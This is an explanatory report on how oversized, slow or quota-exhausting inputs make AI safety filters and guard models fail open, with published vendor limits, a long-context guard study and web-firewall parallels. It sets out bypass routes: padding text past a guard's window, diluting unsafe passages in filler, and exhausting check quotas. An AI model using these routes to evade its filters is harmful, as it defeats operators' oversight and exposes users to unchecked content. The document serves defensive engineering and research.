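# How oversized, expensive and excessive inputs make AI safety filters fail, and what happens to the request when they do

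## How can an input make a safety filter fail?

A safety filter checks text going into or out of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and determines whether the text may pass. Operators add filters because the main model, which answers the user or acts for them, can produce harmful text or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Some filters are lists of forbidden patterns. Others are machine-learning models called guard models, which are usually smaller than the main model.

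A filter also has limits. It can read only so much text, it needs time to process that text, and its operator usually caps how many checks it will run in a minute. When an input exceeds one of these limits, the service may get no decision from the filter. Some services then let the request through. On those services, anyone who can push the filter past a limit can bypass it for their own request, whatever the request contains.

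### Where filters sit and what they return

*SoK* (2025) surveys filters against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and sorts them by whether they act before the input reaches the main model, during the model's computation, or after the model has produced its output. Products often combine several filters. For example, LlamaFirewall, a toolkit that *guardscope* (2026) reviews, runs a jailbreak detector, a check on whether an agent's behaviour still fits its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code.

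Agents need checks in more places because the main model calls tools, runs commands and reads outside material. The guard in *MAS-Guard* (2026) intercepts user inputs, tool registrations, tool calls, tool results and the agent's replies, each before it takes effect. Leaving registrations aside, a task with ten tool calls involves 22 checks: one on the user's request, ten on the calls, ten on the results and one on the reply. Tool results carry text from web pages, emails and files, so a person with no account on the service can write, and lengthen, the text its filter has to check.

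A check can end in five ways. The filter can return a verdict of allow or block. An error means that the program called the filter but got no usable verdict, because the filter crashed, took too long, or returned something the program could not interpret. A check is skipped when the program never calls the filter, for instance because a rule exempts files above a certain size. A check is partial when the filter reads only some of the input and returns a verdict on that part. Partial checks are the hardest to notice, since an "allow" on the first tenth of a document looks the same as an "allow" on all of it.

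Even a plain verdict from a guard model arrives as text, which the surrounding program has to turn into a decision. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. It compared the constraints each program enforced with those its task called for, which a separate AI agent had worked out without seeing the code. Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every constraint. The study covers all kinds of model calls, and safety checks are a small part of them, but one finding bears directly on missing verdicts. Among model outputs that steer a program or run as code, 73% never reach a person, so nobody would see that an answer was empty or garbled.

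When a safety filter returns no verdict, the service must either let the request through, which is called failing open, or stop it, which is called failing closed. *Countermind* (2025), a security design for language models, treats this as a choice between availability and security, and blocks by default. Many services seem never to have made the choice deliberately. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, traces the behaviour to error-handling code. A routine that logs the error and continues fails open, while one that turns every unsuccessful response into a refusal fails closed. The post claims that almost no team knows which of these it has. That is one engineer's impression, unsupported by a survey, but the mechanism is easy to recognise in ordinary code.

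A filter that fails returns no verdict on some or all of the input, whereas a fooled filter reads the input and returns the wrong verdict, perhaps because the sender disguised a harmful request as fiction. Better training makes a guard model harder to fool but doesn't help with text that the model never reads. To fool a guard, an attacker needs wording that the guard misjudges but the main model still understands, while making it fail may take no clever wording. A guard can also be fooled into blocking requests it should allow. tianpan.co describes research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, block more than 97% of the user requests that contained them.

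### Size, cost and quota in one invented service

An input can make a safety filter fail in three ways. It can be too large for the filter to read, take longer to process than the service will wait, or arrive after the filter has used up its quota of checks.

Suppose a service has a guard model that reads at most 8,000 tokens (short words or parts of words), or roughly 6,000 English words, and a main model that reads up to 200,000 tokens. The service waits up to two seconds for the guard's verdict, and the guard has a quota of 1,000 checks a minute. Real guard models have the same kinds of limits, but the sizes vary.

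| Request | What comes back from the guard | If the service fails open | If the service fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens; the guard rejects over-long text | Error | All 50,000 tokens reach the main model unchecked | Refusal |
| 50,000 tokens; the guard's software cuts the text to 8,000 | "Allow", after a partial check | 42,000 tokens reach the main model unchecked | The same: 42,000 tokens unchecked |
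| 6,000 tokens that take the guard five seconds | Nothing within two seconds | The request passes unchecked | Refusal |
| 200 tokens, sent after the minute's 1,000th check | Quota error | The request passes unchecked | Refusal, for every user, until the minute ends |

In the second row, the guard cuts the input to fit (truncation). This produces no error, so a service set to fail closed still passes 84% of the document unread. A harmful instruction on the last page reaches the main model unchecked whether the service fails open or closed. Where the guard rejects long text instead, failing closed works, but it also prevents honest users from submitting more than 8,000 tokens, which leaves 96% of the main model's context window unused.

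In the slow case, the input fits the guard's window but takes so long to check that the program stops waiting. Suppose an ordinary text of 6,000 tokens takes the guard half a second. A text of the same length that takes five seconds uses the time of ten ordinary checks, and the guard keeps working on it after the program stops waiting unless the program cancels the job. Other people's requests queue behind it and may time out too. According to tianpan.co, operators usually give the guard only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the guard is the first to run out of capacity under heavy traffic. The post puts a light jailbreak detector at roughly 15 to 40 milliseconds per check. A guard model with eight billion parameters, by contrast, generates its answer word by word as the main model does and has the same occasional very slow responses.

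A filter can fail because earlier traffic has used up its quota, even when the harmful request itself is short and quick to check. If the quota is 1,000 requests a minute, someone who sends 100 a second uses it up in ten seconds. For the remaining fifty seconds, the service either runs without the filter or refuses everyone, depending on its default. If it runs without the filter, the person who benefits may have no connection to the person who used up the quota. A sudden rush of legitimate users can have the same effect.

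### Why an accident rate does not bound an attacker's success

Engineers measure reliability by how often a component fails in normal use, and by that measure letting requests through when the filter fails, known as failing open, can seem to add little risk. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and its filter fails by accident on one in 1,000. Failing open then lets 1,000 requests a day through unchecked. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and accidents are equally likely on harmful and harmless requests, one harmful request gets through this way every ten days. A filter that misjudges 5% of harmful requests lets through five a day, 50 times as many.

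The calculation assumes that failures don't depend on who sends the request or what is in it. Suppose instead that the guard fails only on requests longer than 8,000 tokens, that it fails on all of them, and that one ordinary request in 1,000 is that long. The accidental failure rate is still 0.1%, but the guard fails every time someone deliberately sends a long request. If that person sends 100 long, harmful requests, all 100 reach the main model. Raising the guard's accuracy from 95% to 99% wouldn't stop any of them, because the guard never scores them.

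Let *f(x)* be the probability that the filter fails on request *x*. The accident rate is the average of *f(x)* over ordinary traffic. An attacker chooses *x*, and so gets the largest value of *f(x)* among the requests they can write. An average of 0.001 is compatible with a maximum of 1, so a low measured rate does not limit what an attacker can achieve. The same reasoning covers the quota route if *f* also depends on earlier traffic.

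Some failures are outside a sender's control, such as a power fault or a botched software update. If these failures are independent of each other, an attacker faces the same odds per attempt as everyone else, but can keep trying. At one failure in 1,000, a person who repeats a request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one copy past the filter. Agents also make missed checks more likely because each task involves many checks. At the same failure rate, about 2.2% of tasks with 22 checks contain at least one unchecked step. But real outages last for a while, so someone who notices one can send everything during it.

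Deliberately causing a filter to fail is not always easy. An over-long request must still be intelligible to the main model, a flood of traffic may get the sender's account closed, and the attacker has to find out whether the service allows or blocks requests when its filter fails. These obstacles reduce the number of people who succeed but have little to do with how often filters fail by accident, so an operator who wants to rely on them has to estimate their effect separately.

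Failing closed stops attackers from getting past the filter by making it fail, but it lets them stop the service instead. It also makes every filter failure visible to customers. If the main model and the filter are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, a service that needs both is available 99.8% of the time. Its expected downtime in a 30-day month is about 86 minutes, up from 43 with the main model alone. tianpan.co describes a familiar type of outage in which every user request failed for forty minutes while the main model was healthy, because the classifier in front of it had timed out. Whether that is worse than forty unfiltered minutes depends on the service. According to the post, a short unfiltered period is tolerable in a coding assistant whose filter mostly catches accidentally exposed passwords, but much less so in a chat product with children among its users.

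### The principle of fail-safe defaults

Computer security researchers had an answer to this question long before language models existed. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", which set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, they credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. It holds that a system should start from no access and grant access only under conditions it can identify. They argued that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a bug in a mechanism that lists what to exclude tends to allow unintended access, which goes unnoticed in normal use. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, so skipping a check violates it.

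A safety filter is of the excluding type because it checks for reasons to refuse, and no one can list every acceptable prompt in advance. A service can still follow the 1975 rule when it handles the filter's verdicts, by requiring an explicit "allow" before a request proceeds, so that an error or a skipped check counts as a lack of permission. Truncation can still defeat this safeguard, because the filter may return "allow" after reading only part of the text, unless the "allow" also records how much of the text it covers.

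The modern name for breaking the rule comes from *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", an entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. The entry describes a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available to it. MITRE says designers usually do this to "fail functional", which keeps support costs down, and warns that it gives administrators a false sense of security. Its example closely resembles the quota route. A network switch keeps a table of addresses so that it can send each message only to the right machine. When the table overflows, for example because an attacker has filled it with false addresses, the switch can revert to sending traffic to every machine, including an eavesdropper's. MITRE suggests capping the entries for each connection, so that one overloaded connection leaves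 the others working normally.

It is hard to say how common the flaw is. MITRE noted few public examples as of January 2008, which it attributed to design faults being hard to fix and rarely reported. GCVE's *CWE-636*, a page in a public vulnerability database, now lists 129 records. One concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, whose connection to the chat program Mattermost could "fall open" when a field giving the channel type was missing. That record is a withdrawn duplicate, so the total includes some double counting. The total also probably omits many unpublished cases.

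In 2025 the flaw also entered the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web application security risks, as part of the tenth category, "mishandling of exceptional conditions". CPO Magazine reports that the category was new that year. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) paraphrases it as covering applications that do not prevent an unusual situation, do not recognise it when it occurs, or respond to it badly. A filter that silently truncates its input does not recognise the situation, and a service that fails open on a timeout responds to it badly. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the category's 24 weaknesses, including CWE-636 and several small coding mistakes that can produce it, such as ignoring a function's return value, detecting an error without acting on it, and leaving out the default case when a program chooses between several conditions.

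Massacci observes in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle* that security designers have always taken Saltzer and Schroeder to mean that denying access is the safe choice, and argues that this may no longer be sufficient for connected cars and planes. A moving machine can do harm by ignoring a command as well as by obeying one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, addresses this by treating ordinary and emergency actions differently. Ordinary mission actions fail closed, so an invalid signature, a missing field or a crash in the policy checker leads to rejection. A small set of emergency actions, such as stopping motion, releasing dangerous force or calling for human help, can be authorized in advance under a separate, narrow policy, so that they stay available when the gate, its clock or the network is down. If the authorization component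 crashes, the robot's controller must not carry out the language model's raw command.

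## What happens when text is longer than a guard model can read?

A service can fail closed only if it detects that its filter has failed, and a text too long for the guard model may give no sign of this. Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in outside material, reads 512 tokens at a time, or about 380 English words. A main model that accepts 200,000 tokens can take in a text 390 times as long. The guard's maker or the operator may decide what happens to the text past the guard's limit, or it may depend on a default setting in a software library that neither has looked at.

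### Why guard models read less than main models

An input check usually has to finish before the user gets an answer, so its running time can add to the wait. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, reports that the detector takes 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre chip, and that a smaller version takes 19.3 milliseconds. A prompt of 200,000 tokens splits into 391 pieces of that size. Checking them one after another would take the larger version 36 seconds and the smaller one 7.5. An operator can shorten the wait by checking many pieces at once, but that takes more hardware.

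A larger window lets a guard model read more text at once, but it requires more computation. Guard models and main models both use attention, a step that weighs tokens against each other, and the computation this takes grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Reading 1,024 tokens at once takes about four times as much attention computation as reading 512, and twice as much as reading two 512-token pieces separately. Makers of small classifiers therefore tend to keep the window short. Meta, for example, built Prompt Guard 2 on DeBERTa, a family of Microsoft models whose usual window is 512 tokens.

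Operators who rent a filter pay by length. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, bills its jailbreak filter by the "text record" of 1,000 characters, according to *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between applications and AI services. The page's sample configuration prices 1,000 records at $0.38. At about four characters a token, a 200,000-token prompt is 800 records and would cost about 30 cents to check, while a short chat message would cost less than 0.05 cents. Checking ten documents of that length for an agent would cost about $3.

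Some guards are built on a large language model and can accept much longer text. Llama Guard 3, for example, is built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But their makers train and test them almost entirely on short text, as *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) points out. Across the 17 public test collections the paper draws on, the average prompt length ranges from 8 to 182 words.

### Four ways to handle the excess

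The program, or the guard's own software, can truncate the text, which leaves everything past the cut unread. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the filter service in Amazon's cloud, reports how many characters it guarded and how many the text contained, so a program can compare the two numbers to notice a partial check. Both numbers are 22 in a sample response in Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails がクロスリージョン推論をサポートしました*, a Japanese post about the service. Google Cloud states that Model Armor, its filter service for prompts and replies, has a similar limit for web addresses and scans only the first 256 in a text for malicious sites.

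The operator can instead split the text into pieces that fit and check each one, which is called windowed scanning. Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends doing this in parallel for anything over 512 tokens. Every word is then checked, but the guard judges each piece without the surrounding text. A threat quoted in a court judgment may look like a real threat when its paragraph is checked alone, and the guard can't detect meaning that depends on the whole text.

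Splitting also takes time. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* documents AISIX, a gateway that puts Microsoft's filters in front of a model. AISIX sends at most 10,000 characters per call, never truncates the text, and makes its calls one after another. It limits the time for each call but not the total time or the number of pieces. A prompt of 800,000 characters would need 80 calls, which would take 16 seconds at a fifth of a second each. If a call fails or times out, AISIX blocks the request by default.

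A guard can also reject the text with an error, leaving all of it unchecked. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a page from the 2024 preview of Azure's jailbreak filter, warns that input over 10,000 characters produces an error. The program that sent the text can then split it or refuse it.

Some errors are easy to misread, though. Bedrock's ApplyGuardrail call checks any text against an operator's rules without running a main model (HKU SPACE AI Hub, *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs*, 2024). One call accepts at most 25,000 characters, according to *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429*, giulio-leone's proposed change to LiteLLM. Longer text produces error 429, the code that web services use for "too many requests". A program that mistakes this for a temporary overload will send the same text again and get the same error.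 The proposed change would split the text and apply the strictest result from any piece.

Finally, the filter can skip the check and return a "skipped" status in its reply. The text passes through uninspected, much as it does after an error, but the skipped check is easier to overlook. An error usually interrupts the program, whereas the status is one value in an ordinary reply, and the program has to look for it.

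### The limits that makers publish

The table converts the published limits into the share of a 200,000-token prompt that a single check can cover, at four characters a token.

| Filter | Most text per check | Share of a 200,000-token prompt | Beyond the limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | 0.3% | Maker advises splitting | Meta, August 2026 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters | 1.3% | Error | Microsoft, May 2024 |
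| Amazon Bedrock, ApplyGuardrail | 25,000 characters | 3% | Error 429 | giulio-leone, undated |
| Model Armor: jailbreaks and prompt injection, "responsible AI", child sexual abuse material | 65,536 tokens | 33% | "Skipped", unless the filter finds a match | Google Cloud, November 2026 |
| Model Armor: sensitive data | 130,000 tokens | 65% | "Skipped", unless the filter finds a match | Google Cloud, November 2026 |

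Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* still listed the Azure limit in the version online in December 2025, though its text may be older. Microsoft allows another 10,000 characters in total for up to five outside documents. Its general text filter, which looks for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, also has a 10,000-character limit, and Microsoft advises splitting longer texts. Filters for customer-defined categories accept only 1,000 characters.

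Amazon's published figures mostly describe traffic. In February 2025 AWS doubled the allowance to 50 ApplyGuardrail calls a second and let content filters process 200 "text units" a second (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits*, 2025). AWS's *Quotas*, as of June 2026, gives the newer InvokeGuardrailChecks call 1,500 requests a minute and lists no maximum length. The 25,000-character figure therefore comes from a developer's report. The error code suggests this limit may follow from a per-second allowance, in which case it would vary with the customer's quota.

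A limit can also depend on how a customer has set up the guard. Tatsumi (2025) announced in *July 16, 2025*, the release notes for a guard product from the company Arthur, that the toxicity classifier could now read 8,000 tokens, up from 1,200. Customers who ran the product on their own machines had to change the value themselves. Anyone who missed the notice would presumably have kept the old limit.

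### How Model Armor came to report skipped checks

In June 2025 Google Cloud told customers of its Model Armor service that beyond a filter's limit "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned". The limit for prompt injection and jailbreaks was 2,000 tokens, or about three pages. The documentation listed a limit of 10,000 tokens for the responsible-AI and child-abuse filters, although Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* for 28 May 2025 had given 2,000 for all of them. Because there was no error, an application that sent a 20-page document could get back a reply that looked like a complete check.

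On 28 July 2025 Google Cloud raised its jailbreak filter's limit to 10,000 tokens and added a "skipped" status for text that is too long. In September it began to skip any file or text larger than 4 megabytes, and on 25 August 2026 it raised the limits of three filters to 65,536 tokens. Text sent as a live stream has no token limit in the service's real-time mode, but the limits still apply in buffered mode. The sensitive-data filter's limit is actually half a megabyte, which holds about 130,000 tokens of English but usually fewer in languages whose characters take more bytes.

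A filter that finds something in an over-long text still returns "match found", so it evidently reads at least part of the text. If it finds nothing, it now returns "execution skipped" with the message "Detection skipped as token limit exceeded." Despite its name, that status means only that the filter found no match in whatever it read. The rest of the text could still contain one, and the documentation of the limits doesn't specify how much the filter reads.

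An application can still miss the status. In Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, which documents the service's reply, the overall match field has two meaningful values, "match found" and "no match found", and Google defines the second as meaning that the input passed all filters. A separate field records whether all, some or none of the filters ran. Suppose the sensitive-data and jailbreak filters check a harmless-looking document of 100,000 tokens. The sensitive-data filter runs in full and finds nothing. The document exceeds the jailbreak filter's limit, and that filter finds nothing either. By Google's definitions, the overall field then reads "no match found" and the separate field reads "partial".

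A program that checks only the overall field would let the document through, and its log would show no error. The reference lists server errors and permission problems as causes of a skipped filter but omits length, so a developer who reads only that page might expect skips to be rare. Model Armor's templates have a setting for whether to ignore partial failures, so an operator who knows about it can choose explicitly.

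### Text that a guard accepts but does not catch

A filter that accepts 65,536 tokens won't necessarily find one bad paragraph in that much text. Chen and colleagues tested how well open guard models find unsafe passages in longer texts. They took short passages already labelled safe or unsafe and set each one in neutral text from English Wikipedia, at eight total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. They discarded any Wikipedia extract that at least one of a panel of guards flagged. Of the 30,400 resulting texts, 17,600 contained an unsafe passage. Some of the texts represented user prompts and others represented a main model's replies.

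The paper's 15 guards are 13 models, two of which were tested in both a strict and a loose mode. The main measure is unsafe recall, the percentage of unsafe texts that a guard flags. Every guard judged 2,200 unsafe texts at each length.

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
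| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% |

On average, recall fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and the longest texts. It fell least for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, by about 15 points. WildGuard's recall fell by 86 points, and at the longest length it caught only two of the 2,200 unsafe texts. The guards' ability to recognise safe text fell by only 1.3 points on average, so longer text mostly makes them more likely to answer "safe". ShieldGemma answered "safe" to every text of 16,384 words or more. By that length, most of these guards would miss more than half of the unsafe texts without returning an error that the program could act on.

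Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, meaning that recall falls at every step, which is true of the average in the table but not of every guard. Recall for NemotronGuardV2, one of Nvidia's models, fell to 17% at 4,096 words and rose back to 25% at 32,768. On 2,200 texts, that is about 176 more detected, too many to attribute to chance. Recall for two other guards rose slightly between the last two lengths. The recovery is small compared with the initial drop, but it means that an operator can't safely estimate a guard's recall at one length from its recall at another.

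The evidence has limits too. The texts are synthetic, and Chen and colleagues ask for tests on naturally occurring ones. When they repeated the experiment on six guards with three other kinds of neutral text (real conversations, program code and Chinese Wikipedia), recall still fell by 33 to 41 points. All 13 models have public weights. The study included no hosted services from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, so it doesn't show whether Model Armor reads its sixty-thousandth token as well as its first.

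### Replies that are not verdicts

The study's second finding matters more for failing open. At 32,768 words, some guards stopped giving a usable answer. WildGuard's reply could not be read as "safe" or "unsafe" for 39.7% of the texts, and NemotronGuardV3's for 36.0%. The rate was about 7% for NemotronGuardV2, about 6.5% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, and below 0.3% for every other guard.

Chen and colleagues scored every such reply as the wrong answer, counting unreadable replies to unsafe texts as misses and those to safe texts as false alarms. This is why WildGuard's recognition of safe text appears to fall from 84% to 57%. A live application doesn't know the right answer, so it has to treat the reply as an error. If it searches the reply for the word "unsafe" and allows everything else, it fails open on every unreadable reply. If it refuses everything it can't read, a service using WildGuard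 would reject about two in five of its users' longest documents, including harmless ones.

These rates were measured on neutral filler text. The guard model YuFeng-XGuard returned unreadable replies to only 0.18% of those texts, but to 88.1% of a public set of long jailbreak prompts, because material in the prompts disrupted its answers. An operator who had measured the unreadable rate only in ordinary use would have had no warning of this failure.

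### What makes recall fall

Putting a short unsafe passage in a longer text increases the text's length and reduces the passage's share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a control set of 8,800 texts in which they repeated the unsafe passage to fill the whole text, keeping its share at 100% at every length.

In the control set, average recall fell 18 points, from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768. With neutral filler it fell 51 points, from 76.0% to 25.1%. (These averages count each of the 13 models once, in strict mode where there is a choice.) Dilution therefore explains most of the loss, and length itself accounts for perhaps a third. This split is rough because a text that repeats one harmful request hundreds of times also gives the guard hundreds of chances to detect it, so the control may understate the effect of length alone. Chen and colleagues suggest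 that the loss not due to dilution comes from effects such as context-window limits.

They then looked inside six of the guards to see how dilution works. A model's attention is divided among many heads, small units that each spread a total weight of 1 over the tokens of the text. The researchers measured how much of that weight landed on the unsafe passage just before the guard answered. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, that share shrank by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model, because the neutral text drew more, whereas in the control texts it increased.

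The guard's scores also change as the weight shrinks. A guard of this kind computes a score for "unsafe" and a score for "safe", and flags the text when the margin, *score(unsafe) − score(safe)*, is above zero. In all six guards, the average margin on unsafe texts narrowed with length, and in several, the margins for some of these texts fell below zero. Over the 48 combinations of guard and length, less attention on the passage was associated with a narrower margin (a correlation of 0.65 after allowing for length), and a narrower margin was associated with lower recall (0.83). Chen and colleagues describe this as consistent with a causal chain, but not as proof of one.

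Two interventions come closer to proof. At lengths from 8,192 to 32,768 words, the six guards caught 47.8% of unsafe texts. Hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised recall to 70.2%. Keeping an equally short stretch of neutral text instead lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the input doesn't help by itself. Nothing unsafe remained in view in that second test, so some of the recall measured on very long texts may be false alarms on texts that happen to be unsafe.

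The other intervention changed individual attention heads. In each guard, 5% of the heads carried between 28% and 52% of all the attention on the unsafe passage. Mostly the same heads do this in the general-purpose models the guards were built from, and training as a guard strengthens them. Chen and colleagues picked the heads that favoured the passage most consistently across input lengths and multiplied the weight they gave it by eight. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered it slightly. This supports the mechanism, but hiding the neutral text raised recall by 22 points, so most of the loss must occur through other parts of the network.

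### Two repairs and what they cost

Chen and colleagues tested two fixes that need no retraining. Chunked detection, a form of windowed scanning, splits the text into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each, and labels the whole text unsafe if any segment is. Head sharpening adjusts the attention heads that respond most to unsafe passages, dividing their raw attention scores by a number below 1 before converting them to weights. This increases the differences between scores, so a head that already favoured the unsafe passage gives it even more weight.

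Both repairs follow the same rule. The guard first reads the whole text, and if it labels the text unsafe, that label stands. Otherwise the program looks up the setting that worked best for that guard and text length on a separate part of the data, and checks the text again with that setting. For short texts, the best setting is sometimes to do nothing.

| Six guards, main test | No repair | Chunked detection | Head sharpening |
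|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for unsafe texts (0 to 100) | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed at 256 words | 1× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. Across five test sets, chunked detection raised F1 by an average of 22 points and head sharpening by 13. On the two sets of long jailbreak prompts, chunked detection raised recall from 74% to 100% and from 65% to 81%. At 32,768 words on the main test, F1 was 40.2 without repair and 79.4 with chunked detection, close to the 85.0 it reached on the shortest texts.

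Guards varied widely around the average gain from chunked detection. NemotronGuardV3 gained 40 points, Qwen3Guard gained less than 2, and PolyGuard, which already handles long text well, gained nothing. An operator with a guard like PolyGuard would therefore add computation for almost no benefit, which is a reason to measure recall by text length before adding the second pass.

Besides adding computation, chunked detection raises the risk of false alarms, because each extra segment is another chance for one, and a single alarm flags the whole text. When texts of 32,768 words were cut into 512 segments of 64 words, the six guards flagged 75% of the safe ones. With 64 segments of 512 words they flagged 35%, still more than double the 14% for texts of 256 words. The lookup rule avoids the worst settings, but chunked detection still wrongly flagged 29% of safe texts on the main test. The rise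 was smaller on a second test set, from 26% to 32%, and on a third the rate fell by one percentage point.

Whether a service can tolerate flagging three in ten harmless long documents depends on what it does with them. Refusing them would be hard to sustain in a tool that people use for reading contracts, but sending them to a slower, more accurate check might be fine.

Head sharpening raises fewer false alarms and uses less compute, but it requires access to the guard's weights and attention scores, so it works only on models the operator runs. A customer of Model Armor or Azure can split text before sending it but can't change what happens inside the filter.

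## How do web application firewalls handle requests too large to inspect?

Website operators ran into size limits on their filters long before anyone built guard models. Many put a web application firewall in front of the site, a program that checks each request before the site's own software handles it. A request starts with headers, short lines that describe it, and often has a body that carries what the visitor is sending, such as a filled-in form, a photo or a chat message. The firewall compares both with a set of rules, many of which describe the text of known attacks. One common rule looks for SQL injection, in which the sender types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written site runs them.

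### Why a firewall reads less than the site accepts

The firewall has to decide whether to block a request before the site acts on it, so it keeps the body in memory while it applies its rules. A server that handles 10,000 requests at once and holds up to 128 KB of each (a kilobyte is about 1,000 characters of plain English) needs up to 1.3 GB of memory. Holding up to 1 MB of each takes up to 10 GB, and holding up to 100 MB takes up to 1 TB. According to Progress' *WAF*, a 2023 documentation page for LoadMaster, raising its firewall's limit above the default of 1 MB increases the demand on system memory. United Security Providers' *Handling large request and response payloads with OWASP CRS attack detection* explains that limits that are too low block legitimate requests, while limits that are too high use up memory and processor time and make denial-of-service attacks easier.

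Websites have to accept large request bodies because people upload files. Cloudflare relays traffic for websites and runs a firewall on the way. According to its *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025), the firewall reads the first 8 KB of a body on the Professional and Business plans, 128 KB on Enterprise and 1 MB on the Free plan. Cloudflare accepts bodies of up to 100 MB on the Free and Professional plans, 200 MB on Business and 500 MB on Enterprise, and the site's server still receives the complete body. On a Business plan, the firewall reads 0.004% of the largest upload Cloudflare accepts.

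Other vendors publish similar limits, most of them between 8 KB and 1 MB.

| Firewall | Reads by default | Highest setting | What happens to a longer body by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS WAF on Application Load Balancer or AppSync | 8 KB | 8 KB | The rest passes unread, unless the operator chose otherwise |
| AWS WAF on CloudFront, API Gateway and several other services | 16 KB | 64 KB | The same |
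| Google Cloud Armor | 64 KB | 64 KB | The rest passes unread, unless the operator adds a rule |
| Cloudflare, Professional and Business | 8 KB | 1 MB, on request | The rest passes unread, and a flag records the truncation |
| Cloudflare, Enterprise | 128 KB | 1 MB, on request | The same |
| ModSecurity, forms and JSON data | 128 KB | 1 GB in version 2, no fixed limit in version 3 | Rejection |
| ModSecurity, whole request including files | 12.5 MB | The same | Rejection |
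| LoadMaster | 1 MB | 50 MB | Rejection |

These limits change often. In March 2024, AWS doubled its default from 8 KB to 16 KB for several services and applied the change to existing customers (AWS, 2024). Google's firewall, Cloud Armor, read only 8 KB by default in September 2025, but by September 2026 Google Cloud's *Request body content parsing* gave the default as 64 KB. AWS charges extra for inspecting bodies above 16 KB.

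AWS WAF also reads at most 200 headers and 8 KB of them in total, so if a request has 205 headers, it does not inspect the last five. The same limits apply to cookies, the small records that a browser sends back to a site. If AWS WAF allows a request, the site receives all of it, including any parts the firewall did not inspect.

### One AWS setting, opposite results

An AWS customer who writes a rule that inspects the request body can choose what the rule does when the body is over the size limit. Under "continue", the firewall applies the rule to the part it can inspect. Under "match", it treats the request as matching the rule without inspecting the body. Under "no match", it treats the request as not matching, also without inspection, and goes on to the next rule.

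Whether "match" lets a request in or keeps it out depends on the rule's action. AWS gives the example of a 9,000-byte body where the firewall reads 8,192 bytes. Suppose one site's only rule blocks bodies that contain database commands, and the site lets everything else in. Another site's only rule allows bodies that contain a business partner's code, and the site blocks everything else. With "match", the first site would block the 9,000-byte body and the second would let it in.

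| Setting | Site that blocks database commands | Site that allows only the partner's code |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Blocks if the commands are in the first 8,192 bytes; otherwise the body passes with 808 bytes unread | Passes if the code is in the first 8,192 bytes, with 808 bytes unread; otherwise blocks |
| Match | Blocks every over-long body | Passes every over-long body |
| No match | Passes every over-long body, even with the commands in its first line | Blocks every over-long body |

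The safe value of this setting depends on whether the rule blocks or allows requests. "Match" stops an oversized request at the first site, where the rule blocks, but lets it through at the second, where the rule allows. "No match" does the reverse, so an operator who copies a safe setting from a blocking rule to an allowing one lets oversized requests through. AWS recommends "match" for rules that block, and "no match" for rules that allow when the firewall blocks everything else. On a real site, other rules may still catch a request that one rule lets through.

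The "continue" setting truncates what the firewall inspects, so it fails open for the unread part on both sites. In the AWS console, the web page where customers manage their firewall, the operator has to pick one of the three settings before saving the rule. Rules set up another way, such as through code, default to "continue". Requiring a choice takes little effort and should work better, because the operator is the one who knows what the site accepts.

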